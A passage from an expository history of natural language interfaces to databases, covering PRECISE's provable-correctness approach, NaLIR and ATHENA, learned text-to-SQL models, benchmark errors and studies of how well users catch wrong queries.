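The products could also handle more kinds of question, and some dealt well with misunderstandings. Parlance, from BBN, could answer "What's the average salary of blacks and hispanics?" with two tables, one giving a separate average for each group and the other their combined average. The user could see that there were two readings without having to answer a clarifying question. Loqui, from BIM, could detect some false assumptions. Asked whether every person who worked on 20 projects also worked on a particular one, it replied that there was no such person, whereas a strictly logical program would have answered yes.

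Some products also kept paying customers for years. Androutsopoulos and colleagues cite two favourable studies of INTELLECT, one of which concluded that English worked well for casual users who knew the database well and asked questions about a restricted subject. That conclusion does not cover people who knew neither the query language nor the data, though vendors often promoted these products for them. IBM withdrew its own product, LanguageAccess, in October 1992.

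In their review, Copestake and Sparck Jones doubted that better commercial systems could handle an untrained user and a complex database. Androutsopoulos and colleagues, in theirs, did not expect typed English alone to become very practical, and saw more promise in speech or in combining English with graphics. One system they describe, Shoptalk, let users type English phrases into the fields of a form. "Put the block in the box on the table in the corner" is ambiguous, but it becomes clear when the user types "the block in the box" in the object field and "on the table in the corner" in the destination field. The form also shows which actions are available.

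Neither review reports how often a commercial product gave a wrong answer that looked right. Copestake and Sparck Jones noted that there was very little published work on practical testing. Hendrix wrote in 1986 that the research community "desperately needs to discover" how people were really using these systems. Symantec had thousands of customers and many anecdotes, but not the resources for a thorough study.

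## Provable correctness and user correction, 2003 to 2016

The commercial products gave users little firm basis for relying on an answer. In *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) of the University of Washington described PRECISE, an interface that was provably correct on a defined class of questions and refused all others. They observed that English in general is very hard for a machine, but that "What are the Chinese restaurants in Seattle?" seems easy. They wanted to define "easy" exactly, so that a program could check whether a question qualified before answering it.

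Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) thought a wrong answer would do far more damage than a refusal. They compared an interface that sometimes misreads questions to a mouse that usually responds to a click but occasionally takes the user somewhere random. They expected people to react even worse if an interface told them that a restaurant was open on Sunday and they found it closed.

### Semantically tractable questions

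PRECISE treats tables, columns and the values in columns as database elements. A lexicon lists the words that can refer to each element. A token is a word or group of words that the lexicon links to at least one element. In a database of jobs, for example, "require experience" and "need experience" can both refer to the column Required Experience. The program ignores word endings and has a fixed list of words, such as "the", that add nothing to the meaning. Question words count as values. "What" stands for the unknown value the user wants, and each column has a list of the question words that suit it.

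PRECISE first divides the question into tokens and requires a complete tokenisation, in which every word belongs to exactly one token. This rules out the kind of error PLANES made when it skipped the word "only".

The program then looks for a valid mapping, which pairs the tokens with database elements under four conditions:

- Each token refers to one element, and no two tokens refer to the same element.
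- Each token for a column goes with a token for a value in that column, and the two are grammatically linked. In "located downtown", "located" refers to the column Location and "downtown" to a value in it.
- Each value belongs to a column, which the question need not name. "French restaurants" leaves out the column Cuisine. But no column can serve two values.
- Each token for a table goes with a token for one of that table's columns or values, and these two are also grammatically linked.

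A question is semantically tractable if it has a complete tokenisation in which all the tokens are different, at least one is a question word, and at least one valid mapping exists. A general-purpose parser provides the grammatical links, so nobody has to write a grammar for each database. Whether a question is tractable depends on the lexicon and the parser's output as well as its wording.

### HP jobs on a Unix system

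To find valid mappings, PRECISE turns the question into a maximum flow problem, which fast algorithms could already solve. Solving a maximum flow problem is like finding how to send as much water as possible from a source to a sink through a network of pipes, each with a limited capacity.

Popescu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" The database has one table, JOB, with the columns Description, Platform and Company. After PRECISE drops "are", "the", "on" and "a", five tokens remain.

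| Token | What it can refer to |
|---|---|
| what | the unknown value in Description |
| HP | a value in Company or a value in Platform |
| Unix | a value in Platform |
| system | the column Platform, because the lexicon lists "system" as a synonym |
| job | the table JOB |

Only "HP" is ambiguous, since HP is both an employer and a make of computer. The program builds a network with a path for each possible meaning of "what", "HP" and "Unix", the three value tokens. In simplified form, the main paths are

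```
what → Description = ?   → Description       → I → sink
HP   → Company = HP      → Company           → I → sink
HP   → Platform = HP     → Platform → system → E → sink
Unix → Platform = Unix   → Platform → system → E → sink
```

The node E collects columns that the question names explicitly, and I collects columns that it leaves implicit. Platform also has a pipe to I, which the diagram omits. Each value token receives one unit of flow from the source, and each column can carry only one unit. The pipe from E to the sink has a capacity of 1, the number of column tokens. The pipe from I has a capacity of 2, the number of value tokens minus the number of column tokens. A valid mapping needs a total flow of 3, so that every value token is assigned to a column.

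1. Suppose that HP is the company. The unit from "what" flows through Description to I, and the unit from "HP" flows through Company to I. The unit from "Unix" flows through Platform and "system" to E. All three units reach the sink.
2. Suppose instead that HP is the platform. Its unit uses up the capacity of Platform. "Unix" can refer only to a value in Platform, so its unit has nowhere to go, and the total is 2.

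The algorithm therefore interprets "HP" as the company. It needs no knowledge of the computer industry to do this, because "Unix" is matched to the only other possible column. If the question were just "What are the HP jobs?", both meanings would allow the full flow, which would now be 2, and PRECISE would have to ask the user which one they meant.

The program next checks that "job" refers to a table containing these columns, and that the parser has linked "what" and "HP" to "job", and "Unix" to "system". It then writes the query:

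```sql
SELECT DISTINCT Description
FROM JOB
WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix';
```

If a question involves several tables, PRECISE builds a second network to match the table names and generates a query for every possible join path. If the resulting queries are not equivalent, it prompts the user to choose. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", for instance, "systems analyst" could be one job title, or "systems" could be a field of work and "analyst" the title.

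### The theorem and its assumptions

Popescu and colleagues proved that, given a lexicon and a set of grammatical links, PRECISE is sound and complete for every semantically tractable question, meaning that it returns only valid mappings and returns all of them. It also detects and rejects every question that is not tractable.

Completeness matters as much as soundness here. A program that found only one of two valid readings would miss the ambiguity and answer anyway. PRECISE finds every reading its lexicon allows, so it can detect the ambiguity and ask the user to choose.

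But the theorem defines a valid reading by the lexicon and the parser's output, not by what the user meant. Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues describe the consequences in *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*. If the program lacks some of the rules about how words combine, it can produce extra readings that it treats as valid. If a user means a word in a sense that differs from the lexicon's, the program will misinterpret the question. If a word is missing from the lexicon, the program will not answer.

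A word missing from the lexicon therefore causes a refusal, but a missing sense of a known word, such as the lecturer's sense of "take" in the university database, can cause a silent error even though the theorem would still be true.

The user may also be wrong about what the database contains. *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE* (Minock and Everling, 2015) gives the example "what are the titles of films directed by George Lucas?" The question has only one valid mapping, but a user who expects the list to include Lucas's student films will be misled if the database leaves them out.

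Asking the user to choose does not always help either. Minock and Everling list four possible meanings of "the Clint Eastwood films": those he directed, those he acted in, those in which he did both, and those in which he did at least one. PRECISE can express only the first two. A user who wanted every film Eastwood directed or acted in would have to choose between two wrong answers, though seeing the options might alert the user to the problem.

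### Results on three databases

Popescu and colleagues tested PRECISE on three databases, each with several hundred questions that Raymond Mooney's research group had collected from university students. Experts had written a correct SQL query for each question. PRECISE answered 97% of the restaurant questions, 88% of the job questions and 77.5% of the geography questions, and each query it produced matched the expert's. It asked for a paraphrase of the remaining questions.

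The researchers reported precision and recall. Precision is the share of answers that are right, c / (c + w) in the notation of the first section, and recall is the share of questions that get an answer, c + w. PRECISE had 100% precision on all three databases.

Some of the refusals came from gaps in the lexicon and some from gaps in the data. PRECISE's lexicon lacked the word "neighborhood", so the program could not answer "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" It also rejected a question about the population density of major cities, because the database had densities only for states. In both cases, PRECISE would have asked the user for a paraphrase, the reply that Tennant had criticised more than twenty years earlier. Popescu and colleagues planned to add more specific messages, such as one saying that the program had no geographical information outside the United States.

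They also ran the questions through Microsoft's English Query and a system that Mooney's group had trained on examples. PRECISE had higher precision than either. English Query did much worse than both research systems, for instance confusing county names with city names. English Query and Mooney's system both ignored parts of a question that they could not parse, which produced wrong answers where PRECISE would have refused to answer. PRECISE answered more questions than English Query and slightly fewer than Mooney's system.

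The comparison may be unfair to English Query, which depended on a developer's model of the data. An undergraduate built the models, spending a little over 15 hours on each database, and a more experienced developer might have done better. The result for PRECISE is more convincing because it was repeated on 70 new questions for each database, which the researchers collected from graduate students. The precision of Mooney's system fell by an average of 5.6% on these questions, while PRECISE still made no mistakes.

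The published theory does not fully cover these results. The simplified definition requires all tokens to be different and does not account for negation or words like "largest". Yet the researchers counted "What river does not traverse the state with the smallest population?" as tractable. According to a footnote, the working program handled a broader class of questions, but the paper does not define that class.

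### A replication

Minock and Everling tried to rebuild PRECISE from the published descriptions, which they found incomplete and in places contradictory. They used the geography questions but left out those with superlatives, averages or negation, because they had too little information about how PRECISE handled them. Their version answered 162 of the remaining 448 questions (36%), all correctly.

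| Reason for rejecting a question | Questions |
|---|---|
| It had no question word | 94 |
| It had several different interpretations | 89 |
| Its tokens could not be matched one-to-one with database elements | 45 |
| The match broke another condition for a valid mapping | 41 |
| It contained an unknown word | 17 |

Precision therefore remained high, but recall did not. Finding no errors in 162 answers is strong evidence of high precision, although a true error rate of nearly 2% could produce the same result by chance. For the 89 questions with several interpretations, the original PRECISE would have asked the user to choose. If the choices had always included the right query and users had always picked it, the share of questions answered would have risen to 56%.

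After a long discussion with Popescu about how the original lexicon had been written, Minock and Everling built a new version that performed much better, though they had not finished evaluating it. The low recall therefore suggests that recall depended heavily on the lexicon, and is only weak evidence against the 2003 figures.

In principle, PRECISE could build its lexicon automatically by taking names from the database and adding synonyms from WordNet, a general dictionary of word meanings. Minock and Everling found this too erratic. For example, one column in the geography database was called "lowest point", and WordNet gives 26 meanings for the noun "point", one of which has "state" as a synonym. So they wrote entries by hand. To answer "What major rivers are in Texas?", they had to link the phrase "major river" to the table of rivers. The program then treats every river in the table as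 major. If the table also held minor rivers, the program would list them too, and the mapping would still count as valid.

### Flights and parser errors

The theorem also assumes that the parser links words correctly, and the flight questions from the ATIS evaluations were a much harder test of that assumption. In *PRECISE on ATIS*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues (2004) reported an accuracy of 93.8%. Their longer paper on the same work gives 94.0% for 448 questions and shows how much of that figure depended on improvements to the parser. PRECISE sometimes returned two queries for an ambiguous question, so the paper reports separately how often the right query was among those returned and how often the program was right when it had to return just one.

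| Parser | Right query among those returned | Right when limited to one query |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 60.3% |
| Original, with automatic corrections | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Retrained | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Retrained, with automatic corrections | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| All errors corrected by hand | 95.8% | 91.9% |

The original parser had learned from about 40,000 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*, where "list" is usually a noun. In ATIS it is usually a verb, as in "List all flights". The researchers labelled the parts of speech in 150 flight questions and retrained the parser on them.

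PRECISE used its lexicon to correct parser errors automatically. In "What are flights from Boston to Chicago on Monday?", the parser attached "on Monday" to "Chicago". The lexicon allowed "on" to connect a flight with a day, but not a city with a day, so PRECISE moved the phrase up the parse tree until it reached "flights". These corrections worked for local mistakes but not for larger errors in the structure of a sentence.

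Using the same theorem, questions and lexicon, PRECISE could handle 95.8% of the questions with perfect parsing, but could not handle about a third of them with the original parser. The 4.2% that failed even with perfect parsing did so because of gaps in the program's knowledge. For example, one request was for flights "leaving after midnight Thursday", and PRECISE had no model of time from which to infer that this meant early on Friday.

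The accuracy figures do not separate refusals from wrong queries, so it is unclear from them whether PRECISE kept its perfect precision on ATIS. Some parser errors made PRECISE give up and ask for a paraphrase, but the researchers also write that part-of-speech errors "led PRECISE astray".

Even so, 94.0% was close to the 96.2% of the best systems that laboratories had built specifically for ATIS. PRECISE could move to another database, but this took manual work. Besides the 150 labelled questions, the researchers had added synonyms, prepositions and rules like the one for "on" to the lexicon by hand. They had also cleaned up the test questions, for instance by removing verbal errors.

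### Reliability and what users prefer

Popescu and colleagues justified their design by claiming that people will not give up reliable, predictable interfaces for ones that are "intelligent but unreliable". They credited this view to the interface researchers Ben Shneiderman and Donald Norman, but did not test it. In their experiments they ran PRECISE on collected questions, so no one had to choose between its refusals and another program's mistakes.

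Users had good reason to rely on the answers PRECISE gave, but they could not easily predict which questions it would answer. Minock and Everling note that even "which films are showing in los angeles?" falls outside the definition. Popescu and colleagues left the task of helping users understand the program's limits to future work.

Kaufmann and Bernstein (2010), in *Evaluating the usability of natural language query languages and interfaces*, came closer to testing what people want. In this study, which they had first reported in 2007, 48 casual users each tried four interfaces to the same data. The data belonged to the Semantic Web, an effort to publish facts in a form that programs can combine, but the problem of translating a question was much the same as with a relational database. The four interfaces allowed different amounts of freedom:

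- NLP-Reduce accepted keywords, fragments or whole sentences.
- Querix accepted full English questions that began in one of a few standard ways.
- Ginseng accepted only a restricted English and suggested the words that could come next, much like NLMenu.
- Semantic Crystal had users build a query by clicking on a diagram of the data.

The participants clearly preferred Querix to the interface that gave them the most freedom and to the two that kept them within valid queries. This is some evidence against the idea that people value predictable limits above all. But it does not refute the claim about reliability, because a valid query can still be the wrong one, and the participants were not choosing an unreliable program over a dependable one.

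*Evaluating Semantic Search Query Approaches with Expert and Casual Users*, a 2012 study by Elbedweihy, Wrigley and Ciravegna, found a different preference. Ten casual users and ten experts tried five tools, three of them from the Zurich study. Each person asked the same five questions about US geography, ranging from a list of state capitals to the rivers that do not cross the state whose capital is Nashville. The figures below are medians.

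| Tool | Way of asking | Answers found, casual users | Answers found, experts | Attempts per question, casual users | Seconds to enter a query, casual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP-Reduce | free English | 20% | 20% | 4.2 | 19 |
| Ginseng | restricted English | 40% | 40% | 1.7 | 93 |
| K-Search | form | 50% | 50% | 2.1 | 64 |
| Semantic Crystal | diagram of all the data | 60% | 40% | 1.8 | 76 |
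| Affective Graphs | diagram of selected parts | 40% | 80% | 1.7 | 73 |

People found free English the simplest and most natural way to ask a question, and could enter one in about 19 seconds. But their wording often did not match the words NLP-Reduce expected, so they needed about four attempts and usually still found no answer. Elbedweihy and colleagues attribute this to the habitability problem that Watt described in 1968.

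Casual users liked Ginseng's suggestions, which made them more confident in their queries. They preferred this guidance to typing freely and producing more invalid queries. The restrictions that came with it frustrated experts, who gave Ginseng the lowest usability score of the five tools. People also often got stuck because they could not tell how to combine the suggested words.

Elbedweihy and colleagues had thin evidence for their conclusion that casual users preferred forms, which ran contrary to earlier studies. Casual users ranked the form highest as a way of asking questions, but they ranked both diagram tools above K-Search, the form-based tool, overall and gave K-Search the lowest usability score. There were only ten casual users, and the differences in their usability scores and in the answers they found were not statistically significant.

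The study also left out Querix, the interface that Kaufmann and Bernstein's participants had liked best. The only tool it tested that accepted free-form English was NLP-Reduce, which did badly with both groups. The two studies are compatible, because people may like asking full English questions when the program can usually answer them and prefer more guidance when it cannot.

Neither study settles the claim behind PRECISE. Elbedweihy and colleagues recorded whether a person found a suitable answer or gave up, but did not separately record when a person accepted a wrong answer. Testing the claim would require two interfaces that let users phrase questions in English equally freely, one that refuses when unsure and one that guesses, and a record of what users do after a wrong answer has caused them problems.

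### NaLIR and correction by the user

The ATIS results give a rough idea of how much a program can gain by asking the user to choose between queries. PRECISE chose the right query for 89.2% of questions when it had to pick one, but the right query was among those it returned for 94.0%. A user who always chose correctly would therefore have prevented a failure on nearly one question in twenty.

In *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases*, Li and Jagadish made this kind of choice central to the design of their 2014 system, NaLIR. Like Codd's RENDEZVOUS, NaLIR shows the user its interpretation before running the query. PRECISE asked for help only when it found more than one valid reading, and refused if it found none. NaLIR tries to interpret a much wider range of questions, including complex ones that involve counts or averages, and relies on the user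 to correct its guesses.

Suppose that someone asks the university database "Which students take more courses taught by Jones than Smith?" NaLIR's method would work as follows:

1. A general-purpose parser produces a tree of the grammatical links between the words.
2. The program matches words to tables, columns, values and operations such as "more than". It shows its best match for each and lets the user pick another. "Smith" could be a student or a lecturer, and the user picks the student.
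3. The program rearranges the tree into a form that it can translate into a query, and adds what the sentence leaves out. The question does not specify which of Smith's courses to count. The program could offer "students who take more of Jones's courses than Smith does" and "students who take more of Jones's courses than the total number of courses Smith takes".
4. The user selects the first, and the program translates it into SQL.

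The user only needs to know what the question meant, and never has to read SQL or guess how to reword the question. Li and Jagadish call this a carefully limited interaction and credit it with letting NaLIR interpret complex questions correctly in many subjects.

PRECISE provably gives an answer that fits the lexicon, whatever the user meant. NaLIR instead relies on the user to pick the intended reading, which works only if that reading is on the list and the user notices how it differs from the others. The two readings of the question about Smith differ by a few words, and someone in a hurry could easily pick the wrong one. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a later system built on fixed queries, but it cites NaLIR as a precedent for its confirmation step because showing a question before answering it takes less effort than explaining a wrong answer afterwards.

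### ATHENA's ontology

Both PRECISE and NaLIR matched words directly to tables and columns, so a confusing schema could cause problems. Minock and Everling found that many of their rejected questions involved one table, HighLow, that did not correspond to any real kind of thing. *ATHENA* (Saha, Floratou and colleagues, 2016) put an ontology between the question and the tables. An ontology describes the kinds of things in a subject and the relationships between them, and is similar to the model Copestake and Sparck Jones recommended in 1990.

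ATHENA translates the question into a query over the ontology and then translates that query into SQL. For the university, an ontology could state that lecturers teach students, and a separate set of links could specify the three joins this relationship requires. If the department reorganised its tables, someone would have to change the links, but users could keep phrasing their questions the same way.

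Every answer that ATHENA gave to questions about geography and academic publications was right. Its precision on financial questions was 99%, and its recall across the three sets was about 88%. This is a better balance than PRECISE achieved on geography, where it answered 77.5% of the questions, though the two tests were not identical. However, someone has to build an ontology for each subject and link it to the database, and a mistake in the ontology or the link can cause the same silent errors as a mistake in PRECISE's lexicon.

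## Learned translators and the errors their users miss, 2017 to 2026

PRECISE, NaLIR and ATHENA all depended on resources written by hand, such as a lexicon or an ontology. After 2017, researchers replaced much of this manual work by training neural networks on large collections of questions paired with SQL queries. As Koutrika describes it, they treated text-to-SQL like translation between two human languages.

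Most of these networks have an encoder, which converts the question and the schema into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to predict the query one piece at a time. Later systems started from language models that had already learned many synonyms from ordinary text. Koutrika gives the example of "How many people live in Amsterdam?" and "What is the population of Amsterdam?" The questions mean the same thing, but only the second contains a word likely to resemble a column name. LADDER would have needed a template for each question, and PRECISE a lexicon entry for "live". A language model can usually connect the two questions without a hand-written template or lexicon entry.

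Learned translators therefore removed most of the phrasing failures that had frustrated users of PLANES and USL, but also many of the refusals. A grammar-based system stops when no rule matches the question, but a decoder always has a most probable next token, so it will write a query for almost any input unless someone has trained or instructed it to decline.

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example from a model called SmBop. Given a question about video games "that are collectible cards", SmBop wrote a query for the type "collectible cards", but the database stored this type as "Collectible card game". The query would run and find nothing, so the user would conclude that there were no such games. PRECISE would have asked for a paraphrase if its lexicon lacked the phrase.

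### Constrained decoding

Learned models also made mistakes that were easier to notice, such as naming a column that did not exist. The database rejects such a query, so the user knows that something went wrong. PICARD, which Scholak and colleagues published in 2021, prevents these failures by checking the query as the model generates it. According to *Never the Number*, it rejects any partial query that cannot be extended into valid SQL.

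Suppose that someone asks the university database "Which lecturers earn more than £20,000?" and the model has written

```sql
SELECT LecturerId FROM Lecturers WHERE
```

A checker of this kind would work as follows:

1. The model gives each possible next piece a probability. Its favourite is "Wage", followed by "Salary" and "Grade".
2. The checker discards "Wage", because the table has no such column. It also discards "Grade", which belongs to a different table.
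3. "Salary" is a column of LECTURERS, so the model continues from there.
4. The next piece could be ">" or "<". Both lead to valid SQL, so the checker accepts whichever the model prefers.

If the model outputs "<", the query lists the lecturers who earn less than £20,000. PICARD guarantees that a query is well formed and uses real tables and columns, but not that it answers the user's question.

NLMenu offered a guarantee similar to PICARD's in the 1980s by highlighting only the words that could legally come next. A person who knew what the question meant chose among those words, whereas in PICARD a model chooses. PICARD's check can even turn a visible failure into a silent error. For example, if a table had columns for basic salary and total pay but none called "Wage", a query that used "Wage" would fail without the check. With the check, the model would use one of the real columns instead,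 possibly the wrong one.

### From single tables to company databases

Researchers compare learned translators on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with reference queries. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) compares its benchmark with five others, including the four shown here. The figures are averages, and a token is roughly a word or symbol.

| Benchmark | Tables per database | Columns per database | Joins per query | Tokens per query |
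|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 1.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| Spider | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 22.0 |
| BIRD | 6.8 | 72.5 | 0.9 | 37.3 |
| Spider 2.0 | 52.6 | 803.6 | 2.4 | 144.5 |
| BEAVER | 101.5 | 869.4 | 5.7 | 316.7 |

WikiSQL, from 2017, tests whether a program can find the right column and conditions in a single table. Spider followed in 2018 with 200 databases and questions that require joins. It tests portability across many subjects, which the ATIS evaluations did not because they used a single database.

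The BIRD benchmark, introduced in 2023 in *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, adds large databases with untidy values. It also supplies hints about facts missing from the schema, for instance that a certain kind of loan requires the account type "OWNER". On its leaderboard, an early version of ChatGPT scored 39.3% with the hints and 26.8% without them. Data engineers and database students scored 93%.

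Spider 2.0, released in 2024, uses databases from real applications, often with more than 1,000 columns. Its queries use several dialects of SQL, and some exceed 100 lines. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes that the benchmark also evaluates agents, programs in which a model inspects the schema, runs exploratory queries and repairs its own errors.

Scores fell sharply at first. *Spider 2.0* (2024) reported that an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of its tasks, while the same approach solved 91.2% on the original Spider. The organisers later withdrew that set of tasks and split the benchmark into separate settings. The most popular, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions on the Snowflake database system. The organisers' basic agent with o1-preview scored 23.6% on these questions. By the end of May 2026, a system called Native mini led the Snow leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider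 2.0* website with 90.3%, followed by one from AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.3%.

Better models account for only part of this rise. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.8% in the organisers' basic agent, 38.4% in an agent called Chat2DB and 61.4% in one from the company Meituan. The software around the model, which determines what to look up and how to check the result, can therefore more than double a score.

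BIRD scores have also risen. Google's Gemini-SQL2 took first place in 2026 with 80.0%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

### BEAVER's private warehouses

BEAVER uses databases that models could not have seen in training. Chen and colleagues collected queries from the logs of three private data warehouses, including one that a university uses to manage its courses and buildings. One question asks about rooms in the "Stata building", and answering it involves several steps that the schema does not spell out:

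1. The program must find the table of rooms, FCLT_ROOMS, among about a hundred tables.
2. This table identifies buildings only by number, so the program has to look in another table to learn that the Stata building is number 32.
3. To find out which courses meet in a room, it must match the column FCLT_ROOM_KEY with a column in another table called MEET_PLACE. No foreign key links them, so the program has to notice that they contain the same values.

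The best combination that Chen and colleagues tested, an agent called ReFoRCE with Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 11.4% of BEAVER's questions correctly, compared with 10.8% for ReFoRCE with GPT-5.2. When they gave the program the right tables, joins, columns and local facts, along with a breakdown of each question into parts, accuracy rose to 30.1%.

Query complexity was a greater difficulty than unfamiliar names and codes. Across seven models, ReFoRCE averaged 32.0% on simple queries that required local knowledge, but only 7.2% on complex queries that required none. Only 254 of BEAVER's 9,128 queries come directly from the logs, and most are new combinations of logged patterns. But ReFoRCE did no better on the logged queries, averaging 8.2%, so the low scores do not seem to result from unnatural combinations.

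These figures probably understate what the best systems could do by late 2026. Chen and colleagues did not test any of the systems that scored above 80% on Spider 2.0-Snow, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2. Even so, BEAVER shows that a program can do well on public databases and badly on a company's own. *BenchPress* (2025) therefore recommends that organisations test a model on their own data before deploying it.

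Many of the errors would be hard for a user to see. Chen and colleagues examined 275 wrong queries that models had written with the extra help, and 10.6% of the errors were missing conditions. One question was about academic buildings that the institution owned, but the query left out both conditions and returned every building. PLANES had made the same kind of mistake when it skipped the word "only".

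### Two queries that agree by accident

All these scores measure execution accuracy, which gives no credit for declining. If a program is right with probability *p*, guessing scores *p* points on average and declining scores zero, so a developer who wants a high score should make the program answer everything. Under the early ATIS rule, which counted a wrong answer double, a guess adds 2(1 − *p*) errors on average and declining adds one, so guessing is better only if *p* is above one half.

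Execution accuracy can also give a point to a wrong query. Suppose that the university's TAKES table has only two rows:

| StudentId | CourseId | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 62 |
| 2 | 10 | 71 |

Someone asks how many students are taking courses, and two programs write different queries:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Takes;
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT StudentId) FROM Takes;
```

The first query counts registrations and the second counts students. Both return 2, so a benchmark that used only this table would accept either. If student 1 also registers for course 11, the first query returns 3 and the second still returns 2. A company that had tested the first query on the smaller table would then get wrong figures without any change to the program.

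Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured how often this can happen on Spider. They found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries returned identical results on Spider's databases. They also made small changes to reference queries and kept the changed versions whose results differed from the original's on at least one database in a larger set. About 7% of these returned the same results as the originals on Spider's own databases.

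The larger set was a distilled test suite, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2020. They generated many random databases for each schema and selected a few. A query passes only if it returns the same result as the reference query on every database in the suite. In the example above, a database in which one student takes two courses would be worth including, because the two queries return different results on it. Spider's organisers made test-suite accuracy their official measure later that year. Of the 688 pairs that Liu and colleagues found, only 0.44%, or about three, still agreed on the suite.

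A stricter test may not be a more accurate one. Liu and colleagues asked two SQL experts to judge answers from two models without knowing which answers had passed the test suite. Among answers that passed, the experts judged 17.7% of one model's and 15.1% of the other's to be wrong. Among answers that failed, they judged only 36.8% and 36.3% to be wrong. The suite does separate better answers from worse ones, but the experts found most of the answers it rejected acceptable or at least not clearly wrong. Some had failed because the question was vague or because a random database contained data that could not occur in practice.

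Scoring against a single reference query can also mark reasonable answers as wrong. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, note that a request for "a list of customers" could return their names, their identifiers or both. Their software can compare a query with several references and ignore extra columns. It can also exclude cases where both results are empty, since two empty results match even when the queries are unrelated.

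### Errors in the reference queries

The test suite still depends on the reference query, which may be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a Spider 2.0 question about the weather within five kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query's writer swapped the coordinates, so the query searched for weather in north-western Ukraine, and a program that used the correct order would have been marked wrong.

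One BIRD question asks which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The accompanying hint and the reference query both treat this range as "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. A program that followed the hint would therefore be marked correct, while one that answered the question as written could be marked wrong.

Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to look for such problems and had SQL experts make the final decisions. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports a separate manual check of BIRD's development set, which took 15 days. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, instead automated the whole process. They had four language models answer each question independently and treated it as suspicious if the models agreed with each other but not with the reference. If each model were right 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all four would be wrong and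 still agree would be at most

(1 − 0.65)⁴ ≈ 1.5%

Models' mistakes are not independent, however. Ning and colleagues found that for more than 80% of the questions SmBop got wrong, at least one of two other models was also wrong, although the models often made different mistakes. As well as checking whether models agreed, Zhou and colleagues checked the structure of each query and estimated which model was most reliable for which kind of query. On 298 hand-checked questions, their method identified faulty references better than a simple majority vote of the four models.

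| Source | Questions checked | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | 62.8% |
| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534 from BIRD | 26.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | 200 from BIRD | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues, automated estimate | BIRD development set | about 37% |
| Zhou and colleagues, automated estimate | Spider development set | about 27% |
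| Liu and colleagues, estimate | 508 from a variant of Spider | 17.5% |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Jin and Zhu included ambiguous questions, while the figure from Liu and colleagues covers only faulty reference queries. But even the lowest figure is larger than most gaps between leading systems. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a difference of up to about five percentage points on BIRD's development set is too small to show which of two systems is better. By their estimate, the top system could not be reliably distinguished from the next 20.

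The errors are also hard to remove. BIRD's organisers released a corrected development set in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found in their sample of 200 remained. Spider 2.0's organisers have also kept revising their evaluation. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that they found many tasks had several valid queries with different correct results. They updated the reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy, so the rate of 62.8% may no longer apply.

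Faulty references can make a system look worse than it is. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to first, while other systems lost points. In *GBV-SQL* (2025), an audit of one system's results on Spider found 183 faulty references among the questions the system had failed and 62 among those it had passed. Some passes may therefore have been wrong answers that matched a wrong reference. A limit on a system's error rate calculated from such labels will be unreliable.

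Accuracy of 80% or 90% on these benchmarks is good evidence that models can now interpret a wide range of questions, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right, especially on a company's own database.

### How much a careful user could catch

A user who checks the answers may catch some of the errors. Let *c* and *w* again be the shares of right answers and silent errors, and let *d* be the share of silent errors that the user catches. If the user never rejects a right answer, the share of wrong answers among those the user accepts is

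w(1 − d) / (c + w(1 − d))

If a program gets 80% of questions right and 20% wrong, and the user catches none of the errors, 20% of the answers the user accepts are wrong. That share falls to 11% if the user catches half the errors and to 2.4% if the user catches nine in ten. Catching half the errors would therefore help about as much as halving the number the program makes.

Researchers have measured related abilities more often than *d* itself. In *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery*, Ning and colleagues tested how well people could repair wrong queries. They recruited 26 people at a US university: nine SQL novices, ten with some knowledge and seven experienced users. Each had 45 minutes to work through as many queries as possible. All the queries were wrong and came from models of the time, when accuracy on Spider was about 75%.

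For each query, the software offered one of four kinds of help:

| Help with the query | Correctly repaired | Ranked most useful by |
|---|---|---|
| None: the person read the result and edited the SQL | 55% | 7 people |
| Step-by-step explanation with intermediate results | 56% | 13 people |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 5 people |
| Conversation with a chatbot | 53% | 1 person |

The differences in repair rates were not statistically significant. People repaired 73% of the easy queries but only 30% of the hard ones. They preferred the step-by-step explanation, and most said it helped them find the faulty part of a query. About half said it did not help them fix that part, because its menus let them replace a wrong word but not add or reorganise parts of the query. It also gave little help in checking whether a repair had worked. The chatbot often introduced new errors.

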